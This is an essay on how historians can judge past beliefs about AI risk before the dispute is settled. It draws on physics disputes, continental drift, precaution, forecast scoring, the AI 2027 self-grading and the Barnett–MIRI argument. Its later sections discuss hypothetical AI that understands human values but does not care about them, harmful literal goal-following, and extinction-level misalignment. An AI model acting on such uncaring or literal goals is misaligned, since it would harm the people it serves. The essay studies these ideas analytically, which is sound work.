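Collins has the stronger argument about use. Researchers can foresee that a finding will help somebody without distorting it. But he can't dismiss access as easily, because it changes the study itself. If one side hands over its letters and the other sends a press officer, the historian will know the first side better no matter how fair she tries to be. Richards noticed that this can also hurt the side that cooperates. She could describe the private motives of Pauling and Cameron in detail, while their opponents' motives stayed hidden and might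 therefore look purer.

Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, later complained that Collins and others had changed his "almost always" to "always" and portrayed him as urging researchers to join the weaker side. He also pointed out that the side with less scientific credibility may have more money and power. Examples are tobacco companies and the dispute over nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth. When Martin circulated a draft about that dispute, a prominent critic of the theory welcomed the draft and more than one supporter was hostile to it, although the critics' side included the US Department of Defense.

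It is hard to say whom a symmetric history of AI risk would help in 2026. Twenty years earlier, it would probably have helped the few people who feared extinction, since most computer scientists ignored them. Now there are prominent scientists on both sides, and neither side clearly has less scientific credibility. Problems with access are easier to predict, because AI companies hold many of the most useful records, including internal tests and messages, and can decide which historians see them.

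### Solar neutrinos

Two sociological studies of physics disputes, written while the disputes were still open, show how well such histories last, because physicists later found the answers. One is Trevor Pinch's *Confronting Nature* (1986), on the missing neutrinos from the Sun. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, and the Sun's nuclear reactions produce huge numbers of them.

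In the 1960s the American chemist Raymond Davis put about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid in a tank deep in a South Dakota gold mine. Very occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, which Davis flushed out and counted. The astrophysicist John Bahcall used a model of the Sun to calculate how many argon atoms to expect. Later versions of his calculation implied about three every two days, but Davis found about one.

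Pinch interviewed the people involved and didn't decide who was right. He described how Davis ran tests that his critics asked for, including some he thought unnecessary, and how this helped persuade them that he could count a few atoms in a huge tank. Pinch also pointed out that Davis could report the same result as marks on a graph, as argon atoms, or as neutrinos from the Sun. Each report assumed more than the one before and gave critics more to attack.

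The answer came from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a tank of 1,000 tonnes of heavy water in a Canadian nickel mine. Neutrinos come in three types. The Sun makes only electron neutrinos, which were the only type Davis could detect. In 2001 the Sudbury team compared its count of electron neutrinos with measurements from Japan that were partly sensitive to the other types, and found signs that some had changed type on the way to Earth.

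In 2002 the team counted all three types together. About 5.1 million neutrinos from one of the Sun's reactions were crossing each square centimetre every second, and only about 1.8 million of them were still electron neutrinos. Bahcall's model had predicted 5.05 million in total, though the prediction was uncertain by about a fifth, so the close match was partly luck. Davis had counted correctly and Bahcall's model of the Sun was right. The mistake was an assumption about neutrinos that both had made when comparing their numbers.

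Latour had used this dispute in 1987 as an example of an open question. He described the Sun as sometimes on the side of the theorists, who accused Davis of a mistake, and sometimes on the side of the experimenters, who accused the theorists of inventing a fictional Sun. He chose no winner, so he had no verdict to withdraw, but his description suggested that one camp had to be wrong, which turned out to be false. Declining to pick a winner doesn't protect a historian who has described the choices too narrowly. Physicists had suggested in the late 1960s that neutrinos might change type, so Latour could have included that possibility.

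Judging the quality of the evidence also helped before anyone knew the answer. Davis's tests had made a counting error unlikely, and in the 1990s measurements of sound waves inside the Sun agreed with the solar model to within a fraction of a per cent. Because the experiment and the model both looked so strong, many physicists had begun to suspect, before the Sudbury results came out, that they had misunderstood neutrinos. A historian who refused to compare evidence until the dispute closed would have had trouble explaining why they suspected this.

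The dispute over AI could end in a similar way. People who expect machines to surpass humans and people who expect humans to keep control of their machines usually appear on opposite sides, but both expectations could come true. A historian who sorted everyone into the alarmed and the sceptical would have no way to describe that outcome.

### Gravitational waves

Collins began studying the search for gravitational waves in the early 1970s. Einstein's theory predicts that violent events in space send out these waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them. He had hung heavy aluminium bars in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, and reported that the bars often shook at the same moment.

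Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins argued that the negative results could not have forced them to, because of the experimenter's regress. Until physicists knew whether strong waves were reaching the Earth, they couldn't know whether a detector that found none was working. In his account, it took one critic's forceful campaign to turn scattered doubts into general disbelief.

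The philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin objected in 1994 that physicists had escaped the regress by ordinary means. They fed artificial pulses into their detectors to check that the detectors would respond. Critics also found mistakes in Weber's work, including an error in a computer program. Most embarrassingly, Weber reported that his detector and one in Rochester had responded at the same moment, but the signals were about four hours apart because one laboratory had recorded Greenwich time and the other local time. Franklin concluded that the critics had won because they had better evidence. Collins replied that none of this was decisive by itself and that Weber had answers to much of it. For instance, the artificial pulses might not have resembled real waves.

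Collins shows that a determined physicist could have gone on defending Weber. But evidence can justify a conclusion without forcing everyone to accept it. The mistake about the clocks was a good reason to distrust Weber's other coincidences, and physicists could see that in the 1970s without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

On 14 September 2015, two much more sensitive instruments, in Louisiana and Washington State, recorded a gravitational wave from two black holes that had merged more than a billion years earlier. The wave changed the length of each instrument's 4-kilometre arms by several hundred times less than the width of a proton, far too little for Weber's bars to detect. So gravitational waves are real, but Weber's critics were right to reject his evidence.

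Consensus came much sooner than the 30 or 40 years in Collins's example. Three leaders of the project shared a Nobel Prize in 2017. Collins published *Gravity's Kiss* the same year and, with the result known, could subtitle it *The Detection of Gravitational Waves*. He had subtitled his 2004 book *The Search for Gravitational Waves*, which was accurate whether or not there was anything to find.

The table shows what happened to some sentences that a historian might have written while the two disputes were open.

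| Sentence a historian might have written | After the answer |
|---|---|
| Davis found about a third of the argon that Bahcall's calculation implied | Stands |
| Either Davis or Bahcall's model of the Sun must be wrong | Has to go |
| Davis persuaded his critics partly by running the tests they asked for | Stands |
| Weber reported waves, and other groups could not find them | Stands |
| Weber was chasing something that doesn't exist | Has to go |
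| Weber was the first person to detect gravitational waves | Has to go |
| Weber's claim about Rochester depended on a mistake about the clocks | Stands |

The sentence about the clocks criticises one side's evidence, and it lasted as well as the neutral ones. The disagreement between Collins and Franklin also survived the 2015 detection of a gravitational wave, because neither had defended Weber's signals. They disagreed about why physicists stopped believing him in the 1970s, which the detection can't settle.

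## Standards for judging a belief before its truth is known

A historian who pointed out Joseph Weber's mistake about the clocks in 1975 would have been judging his evidence, not his conclusion. There are five questions she can ask about any past belief:

1. Was it true?
2. Did the evidence of its time justify it?
3. Was it worth pursuing, meaning that it deserved further work on that evidence?
4. Was it prudent to act on?
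5. Were the holder's probabilities accurate over many forecasts?

Historians can judge a belief about AI risk before the central question is resolved, except on whether it is true. Nobody can score a forecast before its date, but most forecasts concern nearer and smaller events than the end of humanity.

### Beliefs that pass one test and fail another

In 1610 the astronomer Johannes Kepler thought Mars had two moons. The Earth had one and Galileo had just found four around Jupiter, so two for Mars, which lies between them, would make each number double the last. Asaph Hall found Mars's two moons in 1877. Kepler was right about Mars, but his evidence was almost worthless, and the pattern itself was wrong, since Jupiter turned out to have dozens of moons.

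Urbain Le Verrier had good reasons for a false belief. In 1846 he predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he applied similar reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit was rotating slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and suggested that unseen matter lay closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet they called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. But it was reasonable to look for Vulcan, because the same method had already led to Neptune.

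Whether a belief was justified can also depend on who held it. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the carbon dioxide from burning coal might warm the Earth. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, says this was about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus, and compares scientists to a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they are informative. Such rules make a scientific community slower to accept new ideas than its most far-sighted members, but they also keep out a lot of nonsense. So Arrhenius may have been justified in believing his estimate while his colleagues were justified in not yet treating it as established.

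A pilot who lands early because a smoke sensor in the hold goes off acts prudently even if she thinks the sensor is probably faulty. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days has done well if it rains on about 70 of them, and the dry days don't count as mistakes.

### Laudan's context of pursuit

The American philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists decide separately whether to treat a theory as true (the "context of acceptance") and whether to work on it (the "context of pursuit"). A scientist can sensibly accept one theory while working on a rival that contradicts it.

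Laudan's examples are theories that were weaker than their rivals when people took them up. Aristotle's followers could solve more problems than Galileo could, but Galileo quickly solved several that they had failed to solve. John Dalton's early atomic theory also faced serious difficulties, but unlike the rival chemistry, it predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions and simple multiples of them. For example, a given weight of carbon combines with exactly twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide.

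Pursuing a hypothesis means making it more precise, drawing out its consequences and testing them. None of this requires believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) compare the decision to pursue a hypothesis to an investment, in which researchers weigh what they might learn and how likely they are to learn it against the cost. Physicists building the Large Hadron Collider could expect to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out, so they didn't need to be confident that it existed.

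Laudan also proposed the rule that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals. Dunja Šešelja, a philosopher of science, objects in her doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach to Methodology*, that only one tradition can be the fastest at a given time, while a community may have good reason to pursue several. She thinks science needs spare theories in case the accepted one fails. Laudan didn't say that slower traditions aren't worth pursuing, so his rule is incomplete rather than wrong.

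Whether an idea is worth pursuing can also depend on the goals at stake. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer's *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* distinguishes pursuit for the sake of knowledge from pursuit that must also serve practical and ethical goals. For example, someone can think that nuclear physics is well worth pursuing but that nuclear weapons are not.

### Was continental drift worth pursuing in the 1920s?

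Šešelja and Erik Weber tried to answer this in a 2012 paper, which also forms a chapter of her thesis. They thought earlier writers had explained why particular geologists worked on drift or ignored it, but hadn't asked whether geologists in general had good reason to work on it. They set three criteria:

| Criterion | What the theory needs | What drift had |
|---|---|---|
| Significant explanations | It explains things that its rivals explain badly or not at all | It explained why related earthworms and snails lived on both sides of an ocean, though they were unlikely to have crossed a land bridge |
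| Connections | Its parts fit together, and it fits established theories in other fields, at least as well as its main rival does | One hypothesis covered many facts, and it agreed with evidence that continents float on denser rock |
| A programme | Its supporters have ways to work on all its major problems | They had possible answers about forces and about the stiffness of rock, which others could investigate |

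The dispute over the stiffness of rock shows what "programme" means here. When Harold Jeffreys raised the objection about earthquake waves, Wegener replied that rock might resist a sudden shock but flow under slow pressure, as pitch shatters under a hammer but drips over years. He could point to Scandinavia, which was still rising thousands of years after its ice sheet melted, apparently because rock was flowing back underneath. This didn't prove that continents moved thousands of kilometres, but it gave geologists something to study next.

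A theory also has to grow to remain worth pursuing. The American geologist Frederick Wright saw that continental drift predicted a close match between the rocks of South America and South Africa. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit to go to South America and check. Some rock layers changed less across the ocean than within either continent, and du Toit concluded that the two coasts had once been at most 400 to 800 kilometres apart.

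Šešelja and Weber conclude that continental drift was worth pursuing from the start and remained so throughout the first half of the twentieth century. In their view, geologists could rationally decline to accept it, but not dismiss it as unworthy of further work. Opponents of drift differed on whether it deserved that work. Chester Longwell argued against drift in 1928 but thought it might produce "valuable results" if geologists tested it fairly as a working hypothesis, whereas Bailey Willis called it a fairy tale in 1944.

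The finding is more secure for the 1920s than for later decades. The historian Rachel Laudan thought the theory of continental drift made no progress, or even regressed, between 1930 and 1955. Šešelja and Weber point to new work in the 1930s, including gravity measurements at sea, but they found no growth in the 1940s, which they attribute partly to the Second World War.

The main objection is that American geologists of the time had their own standards, which called for weighing several hypotheses at once and doing thorough fieldwork before any grand theory. Šešelja and Weber answer that these standards explain why Americans disliked Wegener's manner and refused to accept continental drift, but give no reason to stop investigating it. If anything, the rule about weighing several hypotheses was a reason to include drift. The same geologists also relied on land bridges, whose rise and fall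 they couldn't explain either.

That is a good answer, but the study also applies the criteria to only one theory, whose main claim later turned out to be true. It therefore can't show whether a false theory, such as Hanns Hörbiger's universe of ice, would have failed them. Applying the criteria to rejected theories would be a better test. The historian Hasok Chang has done something similar with his own criteria, arguing that chemists had no good reason to abandon phlogiston as completely as they did.

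A verdict of this kind also doesn't explain what people did. Weber and Šešelja (2020) argued in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate* that geologists accepted the theory of the 1960s because it solved problems that Wegener's couldn't. Pellegrini (2022) replied in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* that a philosopher who compares two theories afterwards and prefers one hasn't shown that scientists chose it for the same reason. He cites a 1978 survey in which geologists' acceptance of the new theory had little to do with how well they knew the literature. His objection is about accepting a theory, but it also applies to pursuing one, because showing that drift deserved work in 1925 doesn't show that anyone worked on it for that reason.

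Weber and Šešelja add in a note that continental drift wasn't ready for acceptance in settings where people must consider what happens if they are wrong. That hardly mattered in the 1920s, because a geologist who worked on drift mainly risked wasting time. The consequences of error matter much more when the belief is a warning of disaster.

### Inductive risk and the prudential standard

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the idea in 2000 with a case about dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists had examined slides of rat livers for tumours, and some slides were hard to classify. A pathologist who counts the doubtful ones as tumours risks unnecessary regulation, while one who doesn't risks leaving people exposed to a poison. The slide alone doesn't determine which mistake is worse, so Douglas argued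 that scientists have to consider the consequences of both.

Under the prudential standard, the greater the harm if people wrongly dismiss a warning, the less probable the warning needs to be to deserve attention. Price (2023) draws this standard in *Big Bang, Low Bar* from two examples, quoted from Douglas, of institutions that already reason this way. Emergency room doctors admit many people with harmless chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

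The more damage an event would do, the less likely it has to be to justify a precaution. Suppose a storm would do £50 million of damage to a harbour, and a temporary barrier costing £100,000 would prevent all of it. The expected loss without the barrier is the chance of the storm multiplied by the damage. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is £50,000, so the barrier costs more than it saves on average. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is £500,000, and the barrier is well worth buying. The break-even chance is 1 in 500, but it falls to 1 in 5,000 if the storm would do ten times as much damage.

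Finding out more usually costs less than acting. If a £5,000 survey could show in time whether the storm was coming, it would be worth paying for even if the chance of the storm were about 1 in 10,000. A warning can therefore be worth investigating even when its probability is far too low to justify an expensive response.

Price wrote his essay in reply to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harm AI was already doing. He compares this attitude with events the day before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while NASA engineers estimated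 it at closer to 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a much stricter limit, based on airline safety. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight.

Price criticises *Nature* for dismissing leading researchers as fearmongers without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, but he doesn't claim that AI is dangerous. His criticism is narrow, and he has a strong case for it. The median answers in the last two AI Impacts surveys were 5 and 10 per cent, and even if the lower figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above Price's limit. He says much less about how much attention the risk should get, or what anyone should give up to reduce it.

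### Objections to the prudential standard

One objection is that far too many warnings pass this standard. A launch with seven people aboard and a 1 in 100 risk of killing them has an expected loss of 0.07 lives. With eight billion lives at stake, a risk of about 1 in 114 billion gives the same expected loss. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and someone could claim at least that much risk for almost any story about the end of the world.

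In 2008, two men asked an American court to halt the Large Hadron Collider in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had already looked into the danger and pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. The prudential standard had been useful up to that point, because the danger was worth checking. In 2010, Toby Ord and two colleagues noted that a safety argument can itself contain a mistake, and nobody can reduce the chance of that to 1 in 114 billion. If people had insisted on such odds, they could never have switched the machine on. The standard therefore needs a stopping point, which Price doesn't supply.

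False alarms can also do harm. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine flu that seemed related to the virus of 1918. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but about 450 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Officials had good reason to prepare, since the 1918 flu had killed tens of millions. It is less clear that they should have started vaccinating, because they could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread.

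Precautions can carry large risks. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a disaster but also delay medicines that would have saved many lives, so someone who applies the prudential standard only to the risks of building AI overlooks the risks of restricting it. Price bases his asymmetry on the harm that results from wrongly ignoring a catastrophe. The asymmetry is large when the question is whether to fund research or listen to a warning, and smaller when the proposed response would itself do great harm.

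The prudential standard also applies to attention and action, not belief. An expert who puts a risk at one in a million doesn't have to raise her estimate because the stakes are high, though she may have to spend more time checking it. Price argues that people who want to set the danger aside need an exceptionally good case. That is reasonable if they want everyone to stop investigating it, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. Similarly, if a historian finds that *Nature* was imprudent in 2023, that finding is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

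To judge whether people acted prudently, a historian needs to know how likely they could reasonably have thought the harm was, how bad it would have been, and what downsides the available responses would have had. These facts were already settled at the time, so a later catastrophe or a long safe period wouldn't change the judgment.

### Scoring probabilities

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score forecasts that give probabilities. In the usual modern version, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and that number. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance to each of two events, another gives 60 per cent to each, and only one of the events happens:

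| Forecast for each event | Score on the event that happened | Score on the one that didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 60 per cent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 90 per cent scored better on the event that happened, but her confidence made her score much worse on the one that didn't. The last row shows why two events aren't enough. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent both times would have narrowly beaten both forecasters.

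The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance and says so, she can expect an average penalty of 0.09. If she rounds it down to zero, she can expect 0.10, because she is penalised a full point each time the event happens.

Extinction removes that reason, because people can score the forecasts only if they survive. If they do, a forecaster who said 10 per cent gets 0.01, one who said 1 per cent gets 0.0001, and one who said zero gets a perfect score, however great the danger was. Survivors of a smaller disaster could score the forecasts of it, but from a single event they couldn't tell whether someone who had said 10 per cent was badly wrong or a one-in-ten chance had come up.

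Before the central question is resolved, historians can score shorter-term forecasts, such as predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A record over many questions shows whether a person can turn evidence into sensible probabilities, whether she tends to be overconfident, and whether she understands how quickly the technology is changing. Comparing forecasters is fair only if they answer the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

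The usefulness of such a record for judging beliefs about a catastrophe depends on how the two are connected. Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes from small ones because the number of earthquakes falls in a regular pattern as magnitude rises. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in some period will usually have about 10 of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more. Nobody has found a comparable rule linking small AI accidents to extinction. A forecaster could predict every new ability of AI systems and still be wrong about whether people could correct those systems.

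Very small probabilities are also hard to check. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance, probably none of the events will happen, whichever forecaster is right. The two will then get almost identical scores, though their estimates differ by a factor of ten, which could determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

### Who decides what counted as good evidence

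Someone has to decide which evidence was good, which explanations mattered and how bad a loss would have been. If the historian decides, her own views may again influence the account. Although she can no longer write that a sceptic was wrong, she can write that his doubts were unjustified, and readers will infer that he was wrong.

In 1793 the physician Benjamin Rush treated yellow fever in Philadelphia by draining large amounts of blood. He saw patients recover and took this as proof that the treatment worked, as many doctors of his day would have done. A modern doctor would ask how many patients recovered without it. It seems fair to hold Rush to that standard, because the idea of checking a cure against the number of deaths was available at the time. Within a few years the journalist William Cobbett was using the city's own burial figures to attack him.

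Šešelja and colleagues allow a historian to judge people by the standards of their period, or by better standards that serve goals those people had. Rush wanted his patients to live, so he had a reason to care about the burial figures whether or not his profession expected him to. It would make no sense to criticise him for failing to advance a goal he didn't share.

A historian can also check whether she judges beliefs consistently. Duerr and Fischer say that someone should weigh a theory's merits in a way that fits her judgments about other cases. If she praises continental drift for explaining what its rivals couldn't, she should give phlogiston credit on the same grounds. If she excuses a missing mechanism in an alarming argument about AI, she should excuse one in a reassuring argument too.

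Even with these checks, the historian has to use her own judgment, more for some of the five questions than for others. Once people have agreed on the forecast questions and dates, a Brier score is arithmetic. But whether it was prudent to act on a warning depends partly on what she thinks a life is worth, or whether she counts people who haven't been born. For AI, her own views matter most in deciding whether a belief was justified, because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. In 1965, I. J. Good drew conclusions about a machine that nobody could examine. A historian who counts only observations will find little justification for them, while one who gives weight to arguments may find some.

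The historian can judge by both standards and report both results. Where the results differ, readers will see that the verdict depends on the standard. The results may differ less on whether Good's idea was worth pursuing, because working on an idea requires less evidence than believing it.

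## Provisional verdicts on past beliefs about AI risk

By the autumn of 2026 several people had tried to judge who had been right about AI so far. Some graded forecasts whose dates had passed, and others reread old warnings with newer systems in mind. To use such a judgment, a historian needs to know when someone made it, what standard and evidence they used, how confident they were and what would change the judgment. A provisional verdict is a judgment that includes this information.

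### How the *AI 2027* forecasters graded themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, with two different endings, and gave numbers for many of the steps. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are useful even when each is unlikely.

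In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converted each numerical prediction for 2025 into a pace of progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario predicted that a milestone would take 10 months and it took 15, the pace would be about 67 per cent. The group put the overall pace at roughly 65 per cent. At that pace, the progression from automating all coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the progression to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

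The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group sorted the predictions into categories before averaging, so that computing power counted only once, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. It considered computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI systems can do. This choice made the group's own forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust it.

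People can also grade a single prediction in different ways. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI systems repair faults in real software. The best score was 72 per cent when the group wrote its scenario, which had AI reaching 85 per cent by mid-2025. The group counted 74.5 per cent as the best score by then, a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, and called progress "surprisingly slow". *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, looked instead at the distance from the target a month after the deadline. It pointed to a model that scored 82 per cent on 29 September, 3 points short, and called the prediction "remarkably close".

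METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a skilled person. By this measure, AI was progressing at 104 per cent of the pace that the group's model had implied in April 2025. But the group's published graph contained an error, and compared with that graph the pace was only 66 per cent. A historian should use the published graph to establish what the group told its readers, and the corrected one to judge how good the model was.

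The lowest grade, 17 per cent, went to the forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. In a discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the group had mostly changed its mind about the starting point. Suppose someone thinks a boy is 110 centimetres tall and predicts that he will reach 116 in a year. A better ruler then shows that he was really 105 and is now 111. He has grown the six centimetres she predicted, but measured from her original 110, he seems to have grown only one, or 17 per cent of the forecast. That single grade doesn't separate her error about his starting height from her prediction of his growth, which was correct.

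The group had more freedom in judging predictions that contained no numbers. The scenario described coding agents that take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. The group found little sign of heavy use there, but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because agents were working more independently. The scenario also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would stop in ordinary use. The group listed the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 as a potential counterexample. It noted that the prediction excluded behaviour that users had prompted and left the question open, though an opponent would probably have called the prediction a miss.

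Friends can also grade forecasts generously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of Daniel Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote of his 2021 forecast, "He got it all right," then immediately took some of this back. Kokotajlo had predicted American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, for example, but they came in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted hadn't happened.

The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), its editors never change the original wording or quietly revise a verdict, and they publish a reason for every grade. They also tell readers to be suspicious of "partials". The warning is useful, because the 2026 report graded ten forecasts as 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. Its success rate is therefore between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on how partials are counted.

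In August the *AI 2027* group graded itself again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75. Since February the group had dropped the old coding-test prediction, where progress had been slow, and some predictions about computing power, where it had mostly been on schedule. The two averages therefore cover different sets of predictions, and the change between them doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up.

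The group said its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. A survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase, and the group wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. A reader objected that the group's impression of public attention came from talking to people who already cared about AI. One of the forecasters conceded that, other things being equal, readers should trust the chosen measure over the group's impressions.

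A more serious weakness is that the method makes it possible to defend almost any forecast by saying that events are just moving more slowly than predicted. The group says it checks whether events are "roughly on track" or heading somewhere else entirely, but gives no rule for deciding. In August it admitted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, but still thought the scenario was roughly on track. That conclusion would have been more convincing if the group had set a rule in 2025, such as abandoning the scenario if half its political predictions failed.

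Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* forecast, but other forecasters didn't necessarily do better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

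These verdicts mainly concern what AI can do and when. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, pointed out that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment as strictly as claims about benchmark scores.

### Whether GPT-4 refuted the older warnings

OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, posted on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett (2023) thought this counted against what MIRI had written in earlier years. The argument that followed was largely about what the old texts had meant.

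Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. A babysitter may understand what the parents want. If they can also get her to describe it honestly and in enough detail to judge any situation, they have specified it. She may still not care enough to do it once they have left. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack understanding. He argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make AI care about them, and that GPT-4 showed specifying them to be easier than MIRI had thought.

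As Barnett presented their side, people at MIRI replied that the hard part had always been caring. GPT-4 might know what people value without wanting any of it. Both sides could find support in the older texts:

| Text | Words | What they mainly concern |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." | Specifying |
| Rob Bensinger, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) | "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean" | Specifying |
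| Nate Soares, a paper on value learning (2016) | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." | Specifying |
| MIRI's technical agenda (2017) | It is "not sufficient" that systems are "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" | Caring |

In Yudkowsky's story, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares told a similar story about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey wants a cauldron filled, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," said Soares. He explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about, which is a failure of specification.

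Bensinger's title seems to support MIRI's reply, but Barnett read the essay differently. In his reading, the genie cares very much about the goal its makers wrote down, but not about what they meant. If that is right, Bensinger was warning against writing down the wrong goal, and he assumed that a machine clever enough to notice the mistake would have no reason to correct it.

Barnett was right that MIRI had described specifying human values as a serious difficulty, and it is wrong to say now that MIRI only ever warned about getting an AI to care about them. But the 2017 agenda had already explained why understanding those values wouldn't be enough. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. So GPT-4 was evidence against the part of the older argument about specifying values, but not against the rest.

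The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate a specification of human values has to be. Defenders of the older view replied that a specification could work well in a chatbot and still fail when a far more powerful system pushed it to extremes. Barnett thought this reply raised the standard after the fact, because Yudkowsky's essay had been about capturing an ordinary person's judgments. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't show that those judgments would be a safe goal for a superintelligence.

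The clearest mistake was about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 somebody wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." AI now handles English sentences very well but doesn't control the Earth's destiny. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to get so good at language before it could match people at science in general.

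Some readers complained that MIRI's writers were denying what they had plainly written in their old essays. One reviewer took a note that Yudkowsky had added to his story about wishes as an implausible denial that the story was a parable about AI. Authors know things about their intentions that nobody else does. But when Yudkowsky explained in 2024 what he meant in 2007, he knew what had happened in between, and people's memories of their own predictions tend to drift towards the outcome. A historian should give more weight to the original text and the comments readers left under it at the time.

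Barnett also revised his own case a year later, writing that he had been careless with his language. His restated point was that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had imagined an AI that would follow a fixed goal to the letter, with terrible results, whereas language models usually follow instructions as intended. A historian can test this claim more easily because it is about how systems behave rather than what an essay meant. Barnett had also predicted in 2023 that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

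### Three phenomena missing from the record

Barnett addressed one part of the case for danger. Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis addressed the whole case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025. He argued that a catastrophe would require sustained recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly making itself better), autonomous strategic awareness and "intractable lethal misalignment", and he found no instance of any of the three between 2023 and 2025.

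El Louadi misdescribes his opponents' beliefs. He writes that *AI 2027* and the MIRI book both claim superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as one of many possible futures and included a more hopeful ending. MIRI's claim is conditional and sets no date. A verdict on the beliefs he attributes to them therefore doesn't apply to what they wrote.

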